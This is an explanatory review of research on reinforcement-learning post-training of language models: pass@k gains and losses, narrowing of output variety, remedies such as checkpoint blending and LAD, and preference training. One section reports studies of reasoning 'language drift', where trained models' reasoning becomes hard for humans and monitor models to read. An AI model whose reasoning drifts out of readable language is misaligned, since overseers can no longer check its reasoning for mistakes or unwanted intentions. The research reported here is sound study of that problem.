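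In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), who include several of ProRL's developers, tested ProRL's models with far more attempts, using 4,096 or 8,192 per mathematics problem and up to 16,384 on some puzzles. They also recorded which problems each model solved, because equal gains and losses would leave the average unchanged. The later ProRL model and its starting model both solved 2,388 problems, and neither solved 793. The trained model solved 48 problems that the starting model did not, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved.

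Some of these differences are due to chance, since a model that solves a problem once in 8,000 attempts will often miss it in another 8,000. But chance should produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain a ratio of more than three to one.

The results support part of ProRL's case. Of the 48 problems gained, 39 were outside mathematics, and on three kinds of puzzle the earlier ProRL model kept its lead over the starting model at the largest number of attempts shown. On other puzzles, training mainly reduced the number of attempts needed. For a hard graph-colouring puzzle, it raised the success rate on one attempt from 12% to 96%, but both models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, the trained model had a success rate of 28% on one attempt, compared with 4% for the starting model, but after 1,024 attempts it had reached only 30%, compared with 40%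 for the starting model.

### Evidence from 2026

In newer experiments, training produces new abilities in some settings and almost none in others. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess, where they could control all of a model's training data. They trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on worked lines of play, and then ran GRPO on puzzles with one correct solution.

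On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the fine-tuned model already preferred. On harder ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves more often. The success rate on one attempt rose steadily, while pass@16 stayed nearly flat for all but the smallest model. Many of the correct moves that started below 5% may still have been easy to find, since a move with a probability of 4% has a 48% chance of appearing in 16 samples.

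Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a stricter test in *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models*. Their problems describe conditions in which a familiar formula fails. For example, the warming effect of carbon dioxide grows almost in proportion to small increases in concentration, but for a doubling, the proportional formula gives 5.35 watts per square metre when the correct value is 3.71. Before training, they drew 64 answers to each problem.

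In 19 cases across two Qwen models, the starting model never produced a correct answer for a physical mechanism. Reinforcement learning taught the model the mechanism in only three of these cases. How often the starting model succeeded within 64 attempts strongly predicted which mechanisms it would learn. Some of the rare successes were misleading, since only about half remained correct when the team changed the numbers.

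The missing formulas were not hard to learn from other sources. Fine-tuning on a few worked examples before reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 61 percentage points. In another test, a teacher model that had been given the right formula guided the model token by token, and accuracy rose from 0% to 71%.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a similar remedy for problems on which every attempt fails, since GRPO provides no training signal when all the answers in a group score the same. In each of three rounds, they sampled 256 answers to each problem to identify problems at the edge of the model's ability, fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then ran GRPO. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it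 by 0.5 points. The result shows that a small number of teacher solutions can help substantially, but not that reinforcement learning finds such solutions unaided.

Rewarding partial progress can replace a teacher. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a 1.7-billion-parameter model that produced a target response about 0.5% of the time. Training failed when only complete matches were rewarded, but rewarding partial progress raised the rate to nearly 50%.

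*AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence against a fixed limit. The team trained Qwen models to turn descriptions of programming problems into formal specifications in the proof language Lean, first by fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning on more than 8,000 further problems. The final model outperformed its fine-tuned starting point at every k up to 256. At k = 256, it solved 96.3% of 300 test problems, compared with 85.7% for the fine-tuned model. It solved 33 problems that the fine-tuned model never solved, and failed on only one that the fine-tuned model did solve.

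Fine-tuning probably made this possible. Before fine-tuning, the smaller of the two Qwen models solved 0.7% of the test problems within four attempts, so reinforcement learning would have had very little to reward. *AuXSpec*'s models first learned the unfamiliar format from about 19,500 examples, and could then train on a large and varied set of problems. *Where RL Breaks* (2026) describes a related approach. It finds the phrases at which a model's attempts go wrong, retrieves matching text from the pre-training data, and trains the model on that text before trying reinforcement learning again.

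Whether training lets a model give responses it could not give before therefore seems to depend on whether the model has the necessary component skills and is sometimes rewarded for using them. The 2025 tests do not establish a general limit on what training can add, because they cover particular models of up to 32 billion parameters, mostly on problems with known answers.

### Why repeated updates narrow the output

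The losses at large k arise because training favours the responses the model already gives most often. Suppose a problem has two equally good solutions, and the model writes one in 10% of attempts and the other in 5%. A policy-gradient method samples and reinforces the first twice as often, so the gap widens. A solution that doesn't appear in the samples tends to become even rarer, like the excellent response in the earlier three-response example.

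In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) measured this narrowing with Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine three or four given numbers to reach a target. A program can list every solution. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with PPO. The last column of the table shows the average share of a problem's solutions that appeared in 320 samples.

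| Stage of training | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 256 | Share of solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| Step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| Step 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| Step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

The answer depends heavily on which starting point is used. The final model solved more problems than the untrained model, even with 256 attempts, but it could no longer solve many of the problems that the model at step 50 could, and its answers had lost two-thirds of their variety since then. Zhou and Li use step 50 as their baseline because the untrained model wrote fewer than 3% of its answers in a valid format, so much of the early gain probably came from learning the format.

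Most of the variety disappeared at the first decision, the opening number and operation. When Zhou and Li supplied an opening such as "4 ×", the final model completed a solution of that kind 21% of the time, compared with 2% when it chose its own opening. The model could also still carry out solutions it had stopped starting on its own, with a success rate of 53% when given 28 openings that had appeared at step 50 but never in 320 samples from the final model.

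*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) proves that such losses are unavoidable under certain conditions. The proof treats a model as choosing among fixed strategies shared across problems. Suppose one strategy solves 70% of problems, another solves the remaining 30%, and the model uses each half the time. It then solves half of the problems on one attempt and nearly all of them within 64 attempts (pass@64). If training leads the model to use the first strategy 99% of the time, success on one attempt rises to about 70%, but pass@64 falls to about 84%.

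The theorem requires each strategy to be the only one, or by far the best one, for some problems. If one strategy is at least as good as the others everywhere, the model can move to it without losing anything. Liu's conclusion that reinforcement learning cannot expand the set of problems a model can solve depends partly on treating the strategies as fixed. In Zhou and Li's experiment, the success rate from a supplied opening rose from 11% at step 50 to 21% at step 275, so training had also made the strategies work better.

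When nobody can list a problem's solutions, researchers measure variety indirectly. They can calculate the share of samples with a distinct sequence of calculations, or measure entropy, which is zero if a model always makes the same choice and grows as its choices spread out. Wu and colleagues found that some trained models became less certain about individual tokens on average, while their final answers became more alike. A developer who tracks only token entropy could therefore miss the loss of variety in final answers.

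### Restoring variety

Raising the sampling temperature, the easiest remedy, recovers little. Zhou and Li tried several changes to the final Countdown model, giving it 64 attempts at each of 100 problems.

| Change | Solved in one attempt | Share of solutions found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 11.1% |
| Ask for a different method | 28.2% | 12.5% |
| Raise the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 | 26.4% | 12.7% |
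| Blend the upper layers with those from step 50 | 30.5% | 15.2% |
| Take half the samples from the step-50 model | 16.1% | 21.1% |

Blending the parameters of an early and a late checkpoint increased variety without reducing accuracy. Drawing some samples from each checkpoint increased variety the most, but greatly reduced accuracy on a single attempt. Both methods work only if the developer saved the early checkpoint.

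A developer can also change the training objective. Most policy-gradient methods keep pushing up the probability of any response with a positive advantage. In *LAD*, Li and Li (2026) instead set a target with the same form as the ideal policy under a KL penalty, using the advantage in place of the reward:

```
target probability  ∝  π_old(y|x) · exp( advantage / η )
```

η has the same role as beta. Training penalises the distance between the policy and this target, so it changes a response's probability less as that probability nears its target value. Two equally good responses therefore keep their relative probabilities. In a simulation with 50 options and three separate groups of good ones, LAD kept all three groups, while GRPO put nearly all its probability on one option.

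The gains with language models were smaller. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests was 40.1% with LAD, 37.3% with GRPO, and 38.5% with the best entropy-control method. On the programming test LiveCodeBench, LAD's pass@16 was 52.0% and GRPO's was 51.3%, so the extra variety hardly increased the number of problems solved. FlowRL, an earlier method that also matches a distribution, had the same average as GRPO on the mathematics tests.

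Training on more varied examples before reinforcement learning may help more. Zhou and Li fine-tuned a model on several solutions to each Countdown problem, and it found 71% of the possible solutions to new problems, compared with 27% for a model trained with GRPO. The GRPO model was more accurate on a single attempt, at 43% against 33%. The fine-tuned model found 47% of solutions when trained on one solution per problem and 77% when trained on eight.

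### When the reasoning becomes hard to read

Training can also lead a model to write in ways people find hard to follow, which Sullivan and Koller call language drift. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check for mistakes or unwanted intentions. If the reward depends only on the final answer, nothing in training keeps the reasoning in ordinary language.

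Sullivan and Koller expected drift mainly on tasks that a model cannot already do. They trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, each five times with reinforcement learning and five times with supervised fine-tuning. Other small models tried to predict the answer from part of the reasoning, without the question. For a Llama and a Gemma model, which had solved under 10% of problems before training, the reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. For a Qwen model that could already solve about 61%, there was almost no difference.

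The pattern fits their hypothesis, but three models on one dataset can't rule out other differences between the models. The Llama and Gemma models could also solve a few problems from the start, so the task was hard for them but not impossible. In both cases, models from separate reinforcement learning runs were worse at following each other's reasoning than models trained on examples were. If this holds for larger models, a copy trained on the same task may not be a reliable monitor.

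Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. The theorem does not establish whether a developer has to give up accuracy to keep the reasoning readable, and their experiments did not test this. Their definition of drift includes the answers as well as the reasoning. Because people sometimes answer wrongly, a model that always gave the right answer in perfectly clear English would have infinite drift by this definition.

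### How far this applies to preference training

Pass@k is reliable when a program can check each response, but preference training has no such program. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 1% of bad responses. If none of a model's 256 responses is good, the judge will still accept at least one 92% of the time. At large k, pass@k would then mostly count the judge's mistakes.

The same cause of narrowing applies to online preference training, which also learns only from responses the policy writes. Lanchantin and colleagues saw diversity fall sharply with both online DPO and GRPO, though this was in mathematics. The loss may matter more for everyday requests, because someone asking for ideas or a story may want responses that differ. When a problem has one right answer, having several ways to reach it is useful mainly in case one fails.

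Two features of preference training may reduce the problem. First, many loops keep a KL penalty, and the ideal policy under that penalty preserves the relative probabilities of equally good responses. But the penalty isn't dependable. When Yue and colleagues added a weak one to GRPO, pass@128 was well below the result without it. Second, a judge can rank two poor responses, so if the ranking is right, the policy can still learn from a prompt on which every response fails.

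Of the studies covered here, only Zhou and Li's directly measures the effect of a preference-training stage. They tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after RLVR, and compared it with a Qwen model trained directly with RLVR. They averaged the results over six mathematics tests.

| Model | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 64 | Entropy of the first calculation |
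|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 37.9% | 75.4% | 1.06 |
| Qwen, after RLVR | 51.0% | 76.0% | 0.74 |
| Olmo 3, after fine-tuning | 44.7% | 78.1% | 1.19 |
| Olmo 3, after DPO | 50.8% | 78.4% | 1.27 |
| Olmo 3, after RLVR | 61.3% | 82.8% | 1.14 |

The DPO stage raised accuracy on one attempt by 6 points without reducing variety, but it barely changed the number of problems solved within 64 attempts. The model seems to have become better at using abilities it already had. The models differ in too many ways to credit DPO with preserving variety during the later RLVR stage, and results from one DPO stage are weak evidence about a loop with many rounds.

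For open-ended tasks, a developer can replace pass@k with a comparison that people judge. The starting model writes, say, 64 responses to each of a few hundred prompts, a reward model shortlists several for each prompt, and people choose the best of those. Other people compare that response with a single response from the trained policy, without knowing which is which. If the starting model's response usually wins, training has mostly reduced the number of samples needed to get a good response. If the trained policy's response usually wins, the policy is probably giving better responses than the starting model can produce in 64 samples, unless the reward model left the best ones off the shortlist.
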